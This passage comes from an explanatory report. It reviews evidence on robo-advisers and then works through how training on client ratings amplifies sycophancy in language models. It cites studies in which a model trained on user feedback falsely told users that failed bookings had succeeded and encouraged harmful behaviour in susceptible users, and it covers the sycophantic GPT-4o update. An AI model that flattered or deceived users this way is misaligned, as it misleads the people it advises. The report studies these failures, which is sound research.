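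After joining, clients raised the share of risky assets in their accounts by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6%. The share in index funds rose by 20.6 points from 11.6%, and the share of their equity investments held in Germany fell by 10.1 points from 35.4%. The average concentration score of their portfolios fell by 11.7 points from 20.3%. Loos and colleagues calculated this score by adding up the squares of each holding's fraction of the portfolio, so a portfolio of one stock scores 100% and one of ten equal holdings scores 10%.

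Monthly turnover rose by about a third, even excluding the first two months, and the entire increase came from clients buying more. The extra trading costs reduced the benefit to clients, but the researchers had not yet worked out by how much.

Portfolios changed more among clients who had previously invested on their own than among those who had used a human adviser. The share of their portfolios in index funds rose by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the formerly advised. Human advisers may already have corrected some of the same mistakes, or their clients may have been more attached to what they owned.

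Some clients might have joined because they had already decided to diversify, in which case the robo-adviser would deserve little credit. The bank had advertised the service to randomly chosen customers at different times, so Loos and colleagues could look for signs of this. Clients who joined after the bank contacted them changed their portfolios more than those who joined unprompted, the opposite of what we would expect if clients' own change of mind explained the results. This is reassuring but not conclusive, as Loos and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who respond to an advertisement may also be those who were ready to change.

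### Vanguard's service in the United States

Rossi and Utkus followed 55,202 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard, joined its robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. Their average age was 64 and half had more than $400,000 invested, so they were not typical investors. The table gives averages from shortly before they joined and six months afterwards.

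| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fund money in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund money in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Portfolio in shares | 56% | 59% |
| Portfolio in bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Portfolio in cash | 19% | 2% |
| Annual fund expenses | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| Expected return above cash | 3.22% | 3.03% |
| Volatility | 9.29% | 7.82% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.329 | 0.382 |

The average client gave up a little expected return for a larger reduction in risk. The worst portfolios improved most. The 5th percentile of clients' Sharpe ratios rose from 0.078 before joining to 0.314 afterwards, while the top of the range rose only from 0.404 to 0.424. People who had held few or no shares, a lot of cash and few index or international funds gained the most.

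The 16% rise in the average Sharpe ratio probably overstates the benefit. Rossi and Utkus estimate expected returns from how strongly each holding moves with a world share index, which appears to leave out fees. Clients saved 0.13 percentage points a year in fund expenses, but nearly all of them paid 0.30% for the advice. Deducting fund expenses and advice fees from the averages would remove about half of the improvement. Clients also saved time, spending about half an hour less per month on the company's website after the first few months.

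Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal because clients chose to join. Utkus also worked for Vanguard until 2020. Still, the software made the trades, so it clearly caused the immediate change in what clients owned, but it is less clear what they would have owned six months later without it. Some had been moving money into cash in the months before they joined, perhaps in preparation.

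In all three studies, automated rules improved diversification for the people who most needed it. Less encouragingly, clients in India and Germany, where it was easy to place their own trades, traded more after getting the advice.

### Who signs up, and when

A robo-adviser needs people's approval to gain them as clients, though it doesn't learn from that approval. Of about 319,000 Vanguard customers who showed an interest in the company's robo-adviser, 31% signed up. Customers were more likely to sign up when markets were volatile and when their own portfolios had done badly. Those who paid high fund fees or held little in shares were also more likely to join, so Rossi and Utkus conclude that the people with most to gain tended to do so. But the tendency was weak, since all the characteristics they examined, including contact with human advisers, together explained only about 4% of the variation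 in who signed up.

At a brokerage in India, users of the optimiser had more money, traded more and had earned better returns than other clients, though both groups had done worse than the market.

Minimum investment requirements keep some people from using robo-advisers. When a major American robo-adviser lowered its minimum, more middle-class investors joined, but poorer people still did not. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, estimate that the middle-class investors who joined became moderately better off. Scheurle (2016), in *The Effect of Robo-Advice on Stock Market Participation*, found that inviting people in Germany to use a robo-adviser made them more likely to enter the stock market for the first time. At Vanguard, clients were 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to sign up if a human adviser had scheduled an appointment with them that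 month, but appointments that clients scheduled themselves made no clear difference.

### Who overrides the advice, and who leaves

Researchers know less about how often clients override the software. Vanguard's clients can ask an adviser to change their portfolio, but Rossi and Utkus could not observe these requests and report that they seem to be rare. Rossi and Utkus believe automatic trading matters a great deal because people often fail to act on good advice.

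Advice can have some effect even when clients are free to ignore it. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière studied a robo-adviser for employee savings plans that alerts savers when their portfolios drift too far from their targets and leaves the decision to them. After the alerts, savers stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. They had already agreed to a target, which probably made the alerts easier to accept than new advice that contradicted their opinions.

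The best evidence on clients leaving comes from Greig and colleagues, who studied an American service from 2014 to 2018. Software managed the portfolios, while human advisers explained the plan, reassured clients and helped with matters like tax and debt. The company assigned each client to whichever adviser was free, so assignment was close to random. Greig and colleagues classified each client's adviser by how many of that adviser's other clients had stayed.

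Three years after joining, 90.6% of clients assigned to advisers with high retention were still with the service, compared with 86.8% of those assigned to advisers with low retention. Which adviser a client had made no significant difference to their portfolio or returns, so portfolio quality does not explain the difference in retention. A company that trained an advice model to keep its clients would therefore reward reassurance as well as good investments, without distinguishing between them.

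Clients also reacted to losses. The table shows the share of clients who left in a given month, depending on whether their average return since joining had been positive or negative.

| Client's adviser | Positive average return | Negative average return |
|---|---|---|
| High retention | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Low retention | 0.44% | 0.62% |

Most of the variation in these clients' returns came from the market and from how much they held in shares. Clients who left after a loss were usually reacting to something the software could not have predicted. Training an advice model on whether clients stay would penalise it for the same bad luck, and the model might learn to recommend too little risk or to avoid mentioning losses.

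Even after losses, though, more than 99% of clients stayed in any given month. The period included no long market slump, and many of these clients were wealthy and had been with the company for years, so departures could be much more common elsewhere. The advisers with high retention seem to have kept clients partly by talking to them early. They spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others, and their meetings were less concentrated in bad markets.

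This kind of reassurance can help clients by keeping them in a diversified portfolio that they might otherwise sell after a fall, but the size of the benefit is harder to measure. Greig and colleagues estimate that a client would need a payment worth 9.6% of their initial wealth to make up for getting an adviser with low retention. They infer this mainly from clients' decisions to stay or leave, so they treat approval as a measure of welfare, even though a skilled adviser could probably persuade clients to stay in an expensive portfolio too.

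### What clients say they want

Clients who left the service gave 43 reasons. The most common, at 29%, was that they wanted to manage their own money, and another 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of the advisers with low retention mentioned these two reasons more often, while clients of the other advisers were more likely to complain about costs or performance. Some of those who wanted to take over may have had good reasons. But most clients had managed their own money before joining, and Rossi and Utkus's figures suggest that many people in that position had not done it very well.

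Surveys suggest that people want different things from software and from humans. D'Acunto and colleagues cite a 2015 BlackRock survey in which the main reasons for choosing a robo-adviser included convenience, simplicity and not being pushed into unnecessary products. In a Vanguard survey of more than 1,500 American investors, 88% of those with a robo-adviser said they would be willing to switch to a human. *The case for the human element in advice* (Nath, 2023) reports Vanguard research in which 24% of advised clients had peace of mind about managing their investments themselves, compared with 80% when a human adviser helped.

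These figures need caution, since Vanguard sells advice and people who already pay for an adviser have a reason to think it helps. They do fit the money doctors theory, in which clients pay for confidence as well as returns. Peace of mind is part of welfare, but clients feel it straight away, so their ratings will tend to reflect it much more than they reflect fees.

### Circumstances the questionnaire misses

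One objection to fixed rules is that they use too little information about the client. The German bank's four questions don't cover debts, job security or money held elsewhere. Someone who owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% interest should almost certainly pay it off before buying shares, but a rule that doesn't account for debt will recommend a portfolio anyway. A study of Sharpe ratios wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the portfolio itself might be efficient.

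Even a longer questionnaire may produce little variety. When Greig and colleagues grouped clients by how their holdings of shares changed over time, 96% fell into two groups. They infer that attitudes to risk probably made little difference to the portfolio once the software had taken age into account. At Vanguard, the middle 80% of clients held between 25% and 100% of their portfolios in shares a year before joining, and between 40% and 85% afterwards. Some of the lost variety was surely error, but some people may have had good reasons for holding unusual portfolios.

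Better tailoring seems to benefit clients. Reher and Sokolinski attribute middle-class investors' gains partly to glide paths that depend on several characteristics, and they estimate that middle-aged investors gained three times as much as millennials. Some researchers have also designed robo-advisers that learn clients' risk tolerance from their choices, though those choices may be mistaken.

The objection is a good reason to ask more questions and to let a human handle unusual cases, as hybrid services do. It is a weaker reason to abandon fixed rules, because many clients had done worse on their own and the Canadian advisers discussed earlier also gave much the same advice to everyone. For a client with ordinary finances, a cheap, diversified portfolio probably gains more than a slightly unsuitable mix of shares and bonds loses. That may not be true for someone with expensive debts or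 plans to buy a house next year.

A language model could ask about a client's debts and house, which is an advantage over a four-question form. But the client may also say that technology shares always recover. The model should adjust its advice for the debts but not for the opinion, and the client's rating may reward it for doing both.

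## How a bias in client ratings becomes a bias in the model

Suppose a client owns shares that have fallen by 40% and tells an advice model that they plan to hold them until the price recovers. The model can agree, or it can explain that the price the client paid has no bearing on what the shares will do next and that the money would probably do better in a diversified fund. Suppose the correction is better advice, but clients in this position prefer agreement in 65% of comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how training on such preferences affects a model.

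The same 65% can make the trained model agree almost every time or barely change it, depending on how the model answered before training and how hard the developers train it.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the rewards of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, r₁ is the reward of that answer, r₀ is the reward of the correcting answer, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, P is 50%.

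Developers use the formula in reverse, because they have the comparisons and need the rewards that best explain them. Rearranging it gives:

r₁ − r₀ = log(P ÷ (1 − P))

Statisticians call the right-hand side the log-odds. For our client it is log(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or 0.62. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so we can set the correcting answer's reward at 0 and the agreeing answer's at 0.62. The comparisons don't record why clients preferred the agreeing answer, so its reward would also be 0.62 if 65% of clients had chosen it because it was better advice.

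### From rewards to answers

The last step of RLHF raises the model's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, each answer's new probability is:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

Here x is the client's message and y is a possible answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability π_base(y | x), and the trained model with probability π_β(y | x). The answer's reward is r(x, y), β is the optimisation pressure, and exp(βr) means e raised to the power βr. At β = 0 the trained model is the same as the starting model, and as β rises, probability shifts further towards answers with high rewards. Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

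Suppose the starting model agrees with our client 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.62 and every correcting answer a reward of 0. At β = 1, agreeing answers get a weight of e^0.62, or 1.86, and correcting answers a weight of 1. Multiplying these weights by the starting probabilities gives 0.56 for agreement and 0.70 for correction, so the trained model agrees 0.56 ÷ 1.26, or 44%, of the time. Each further increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.86. The table also shows a starting model that agrees only 2% of the time.

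| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 73% | 90% |
| 2% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

None of these figures matches the clients' 65%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this mismatch remains even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. At β = 1, the trained model would reproduce the 65% only if the starting model had given the two answers equally often. With no penalty, a 51% majority would make the model give the majority's answer every time. A slight preference among a company's clients can therefore become a strong one in its model.

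A real advice model is hard to match to a row and column of the table. Xiao and colleagues used penalties in their experiments that correspond to values of β between 1 and 10, so the table's values are not extreme. But real training only approximates the formula, and developers often stop it early.

### When training makes a behaviour more common

Real agreeing answers do not all have the same reward. Some are charming and some are clumsy. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem about any behaviour that can be measured in an answer, which they call g. In our example, g is 1 if the answer agrees with the client's plan and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem is:

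average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it tend to have higher weights exp(βr). For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change becomes:

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

The starting model agrees with probability p, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of its agreeing and correcting answers. For our client at β = 1, the increase is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.86 ÷ 1.26, or 0.14, so the probability of agreeing rises from 30% to 44%.

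The term p(1 − p) matters because training of this kind can only change how often the model gives answers it already gives. The term is 0.21 when the starting model agrees 30% of the time and about 0.02 when it agrees 2% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification practically disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks. But at β = 3, agreement that starts at 2% still becomes about six times as common. If the company later trains the new model on similar ratings, again at β = 3, and measures the penalty from that new model, the effects of the two rounds add up and agreement would reach 46%.

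Some systems optimize for the reward without further training. They generate N answers to each message and show the user the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for this method, in which the reward's rank among the model's possible answers replaces its size. In our simplified example, every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, so the client sees a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With N = 4 and a starting model that agrees 30% of the time, the client sees agreement 76% of the time. The result would be the same if only 51% of clients preferred agreement, because agreeing answers would still rank higher. In real systems, the rewards for agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which weakens the effect.

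For a model to inherit its clients' bias, the clients must lean systematically in one direction, the starting model must sometimes give the answers they prefer and sometimes the alternatives, and training must favor highly rated answers strongly enough to change the model noticeably. An advice model probably meets the second condition on many questions, because the text it learned from includes plenty of investors encouraging one another to hold on. It is less likely to do so on simple arithmetic, such as which of two otherwise identical funds costs less.

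### Why more ratings do not remove the bias

With 100 comparisons, chance alone could easily make clients' 65% preference for agreement look like 56% or 74%. With a million, the estimate would almost certainly fall within a fifth of a percentage point of 65%. More data therefore lets the developers measure the bias more precisely, but it doesn't move the preference towards 50%.

Clients who click at random pull the average towards 50%. If 40% of clients did so and the rest preferred agreement 65% of the time, the overall figure would be 59%. A filter that removes careless clients, like the one Cai and Li propose, would raise the figure to 65% and so make the trained model more biased.

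Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse a related case, in which stressful working conditions push many paid annotators' judgements in the same direction. If a fraction f of the ratings shift by an amount δ, the average shifts by f × δ however many ratings there are. In one of their examples, 20% of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split to 53% and creates a reward gap of 0.12. In our example, even this small gap would raise agreement from 30% to 44% at β = 5, the same increase that a 65% preference produces at β = 1.

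Many clients might favour optimistic answers during a long rise in share prices, and a company that gathered most of its ratings then would train that preference into the model. The clients' judgements would also be correlated, so the company would have less information than the number of ratings suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 can provide as little information as 48 independent raters, even with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group. This arithmetic applies to clients as well as annotators, but the two researchers have no data on whether annotators' judgements really shift in this way, and their paper proposes how to find out.

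### Why counting votes is not enough

So far a single number, 65%, has described the clients' bias. In practice, some agreeing answers will be more popular than others. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the bias as an average of log-odds:

B(x) = average of log(P(y₁ beats y₀) ÷ P(y₀ beats y₁))

B is an average over pairs of answers drawn from the starting model, where one answer agrees with the client (y₁) and the other corrects the client (y₀). If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, B equals the difference between the average rewards of the two kinds of answer. In that case, weak training makes agreement more common whenever B is positive.

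Log-odds grow very large in magnitude as a probability approaches 0% or 100%, so a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers endorse holding the shares, and each wins 65% of its comparisons. The other fifth tell the client to borrow money and buy more, which alarms raters, so each wins only 5%. Agreeing answers still win 53% of comparisons overall. But B, their average log-odds, is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09, so weak training would make agreement slightly less common.

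This offers little protection under stronger pressure. Once β is above about 0.1 in this example, the trained model mostly stops telling clients to borrow, but it keeps endorsing the plan to hold and agrees more often than before, including 69% of the time at β = 3. Clients' strong dislikes would remove the bad advice that alarms them most, but not the bad advice they find comfortable.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula at all. Raters might prefer answer A to B and B to C, but C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which B is positive but the fitted reward model gives agreeing answers a lower average reward. They also prove that this can't happen if the reward model's predictions are accurate enough:

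average reward gap ≥ B − ε ÷ (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. Both the true and the predicted chances of winning must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and B is 0.62, the theorem guarantees that agreement gets the higher reward only when the average error is below about 5.6 percentage points. A less accurate reward model may still learn the bias, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

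### Agreement and shared tastes

A model that has learned to agree with clients will tell one to hold a share and another to sell it, depending on what each already wants to do. Shapira and colleagues point out that B can be positive for both clients, so collecting ratings from equal numbers of optimists and pessimists would not remove it.

Because g can be any behaviour, the theorem also covers tastes that clients share regardless of their plans, such as a liking for a confident tone or last year's best fund.

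The two biases can lead to opposite advice. If a client wants to hold a falling share, a model that has learned to agree with clients would recommend holding it, but one that has learned their shared taste for recent winners might recommend selling it and buying last year's best fund. Researchers also need different tests to find the two biases. They can detect a model that agrees with everyone by asking it the same question twice, with the client stating opposite plans. A model that recommends recent winners to everyone would pass that test, and researchers would find its bias only by comparing its advice with an independent standard, such as fees or diversification.

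There is good evidence that reward models favour confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics and general knowledge questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Hedging the correct answer this way reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. This would be a serious problem for investment advice, since an honest answer about next year's returns has to be uncertain.

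Fein and colleagues did not trace this bias to particular raters, so they don't know how much of it came from human taste. They removed most of it by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, but the same method did not work well for sycophancy. Sycophancy may be harder to isolate because it depends on what the user said as well as how the answer sounds.

Clients may share other biases too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several that could affect human raters, including short-sightedness, risk aversion and a tendency to agree with whatever someone proposes. Clients often find it hard to compare two retirement plans, and the paper suggests that raters who find an answer hard to evaluate may fall back on assuming that longer is better.

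### How much raters favour agreement

The mathematics describes what happens if raters prefer agreement, but measuring how much they do requires preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known attempt in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences released by Anthropic, and had the language model GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected which answer people preferred, holding the others constant.

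Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Training had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues tracked several kinds of sycophancy in Anthropic's model Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. The model became more inclined to praise text that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N selection with an earlier model, that model repeated users' mistakes less often. This is consistent with the theorem, because the direction of change depends on the starting model's answers as well as on the rewards. The models were also already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so ratings can't have been the only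 cause.

Corrections seem to be rated much higher when they explain why the user is wrong. In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote messages that each stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared persuasive answers that endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the endorsement, although for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by picking each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. The results still suggest that an adviser who explains why the purchase price is irrelevant would lose less approval than one who just says "sell".

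Newer data suggest that raters' general preference for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets and separated cases in which the user was right from cases in which the user was wrong. It measured the preference for agreement as the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

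| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52.5% in the third. At β = 3, those preferences would raise a model's agreement rate from 30% to about 56% for the first two and 37% for the third, compared with 73% in the losing-stock example. Much of the agreement in the datasets was appropriate because the user's claim was valid. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only unwarranted agreement, the difference between preferred and rejected answers shrank to between 0.1 and 2.3 percentage points.

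These averages hide large differences between topics. When users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on competing answers, made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from people in five countries to study differences in values, it trailed by 2.3 points on such claims. A losing investment may be more like a dispute with a friend than a trivia question, because the client has a past decision to defend. But none of the three datasets focuses on investing, so the 65% in our example is an assumption that only data from real clients could confirm.

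### The test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often existing reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

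On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected them. This happened slightly more often when the prompt challenged the model's first answer than when it suggested a wrong answer. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On most prompts, the correction had the higher average reward, so optimisation should make the model more truthful.

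They tested this by dividing the prompts into those where agreement had the higher average reward and those where correction did. They then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As the theory predicts, increasing N raised sycophancy in the first group and lowered it in the second. Over the whole set of prompts, that model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The best-of-N result is not very surprising, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then selected the answers, so a model that scored agreement highly was likely to select it too. The experiment does show that the pattern carries over to answers from another model, which was not guaranteed. But it does not show that biased raters caused the pattern, because the researchers did not measure the preferences of the people whose comparisons trained the reward models.

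The figure of 30 to 40% is also uncertain. The researchers produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, one to support the user and the other to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have sounded warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no real mistake to correct. The result is decent evidence that reward models often favour agreement with a mistaken user, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often they would favour a client's plan to hold a losing stock.

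### When the person who asks also rates

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Raters might favour agreement because it sounds kind and supportive, even if they think the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistaken belief and consider the agreeing answer correct. The person who wrote the prompt nearly always holds that belief, but an independent rater may not. If shared belief is an important source of bias, hiring other people to rate the answers should reduce it. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and their own remedy, a penalty on agreement, changes the reward rather than the choice of raters.

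Clients who rate the advice they receive may favour answers that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises studies in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. These studies show that people like agreement when they are the ones asking, but they do not establish that independent raters would like it less.

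The data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the conjecture only mixed support. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, as the conjecture would predict if they were defending their own views. In the Anthropic dataset, paid raters chose answers as if they had written the requests, and agreement with the same kind of claim led by only 3.4 points. Yet across all topics, undeserved agreement had about the same small advantage in both datasets. The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, any of which could explain the contrast.

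Independent raters may help less with investing than with other subjects, because so many people make the same mistakes. A rater who is reluctant to sell their own losing shares may well approve when a model tells a client to keep theirs. But the rater does not have to justify the client's purchase, so using independent raters still seems likely to bring some improvement.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to people who own a falling share and to people who don't, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices. Even a modest difference between the groups would matter. If owners preferred the agreeing answer 65% of the time and non-owners 55%, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 73% of the time after training on the owners' ratings at β = 3, but only 44% after training on the non-owners' ratings.

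## What happened when models were trained on user approval

The best evidence on the effects of training on user approval comes from general chatbots rather than investment advice models. Researchers first trained models on approval from simulated users. Meta and OpenAI have since described the results of training on approval from real users.

### Simulated users

Users of real products usually rate one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the answers. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the first model directly on the best- and worst-rated conversations, without a reward model.

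Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways of pleasing users. For example, when a flight booking failed, it often claimed the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and rated bad news poorly.

The result that matters most for investing comes from a version of the experiment in which 98% of the simulated users who asked for help with a personal problem rewarded sound advice, while 2% rewarded encouragement of things like violence or drug use. The users' background descriptions hinted at which group they were in, for example by implying that someone was easily convinced. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

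Feedback from the majority could not stop the model from learning to treat the minority differently, because training can change the answers to each kind of message separately, as in the formula for π_β in the last section. On standard tests of sycophancy, the model trained with 2% susceptible users looked no different from the one Williams and colleagues started with. An investment advice model could likewise learn to treat the few clients with concentrated portfolios differently, and its average test scores would hardly change.

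Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people rate answers this way. Williams and colleagues argued that even a small number would cause trouble.

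### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, often to end a conversation on a warm note. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more hearts.

The researchers first built a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Only about 0.1% of ordinary replies get hearts, so the researchers raised the proportion in the training data to 10%. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts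 in Meta's live tests.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, both based on expert annotators' judgements. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

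| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Increase in hearts | | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is clearly real. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every message as independent when one person may send many.

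The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight, but the percentage means little because the score has no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not dramatic loss. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so the drop does not mean that users dislike helpful answers. They explain it by the two goals competing for a limited amount of training. Hearts and safety tended to conflict, because users seldom reward a refusal even when refusing is right.

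Training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, presumably because people give hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. By the covariance theorem in the last section, training should favour anything that tends to accompany a high reward, even if it doesn't improve the answer. The version with the highest weight on hearts used sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" too often, and in one conversation it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which would be a serious fault in a financial adviser.

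Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A heart on a fund recommendation may likewise reflect how warmly the model explained the fund and be weak evidence that the fund is good.

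The researchers did not measure whether the model agreed more often with users who were wrong, so the experiment does not establish that training on hearts makes a model sycophantic. They suggest using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to stop the release of versions that users would like less. For an advice model, this rule could block a version that had started to correct its clients.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict whether people keep using the chatbot. New users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week for each 10-point increase in the percentage of first-day replies they gave a heart. Thumbs-up were a slightly weaker predictor. People who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer, so giving hearts may not cause anyone to return. More importantly, retention doesn't measure whether the chatbot is good for its users.

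### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

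OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the several that OpenAI already used to train its models. Other changes affected the model's memory and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

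These accounts make it likely that ratings were an important cause. But they are weaker evidence than Meta's experiment, because neither post compares the update with an otherwise identical one without the new signal.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which looked good but didn't measure sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it and, according to employees, were more likely to come back each day. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

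The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. A company would make the same mistake if it trained an investment advice model on clients' ratings and then checked the result by asking clients whether they liked it.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But the restored version, from late March, had a similar fault. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

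### What OpenAI changed

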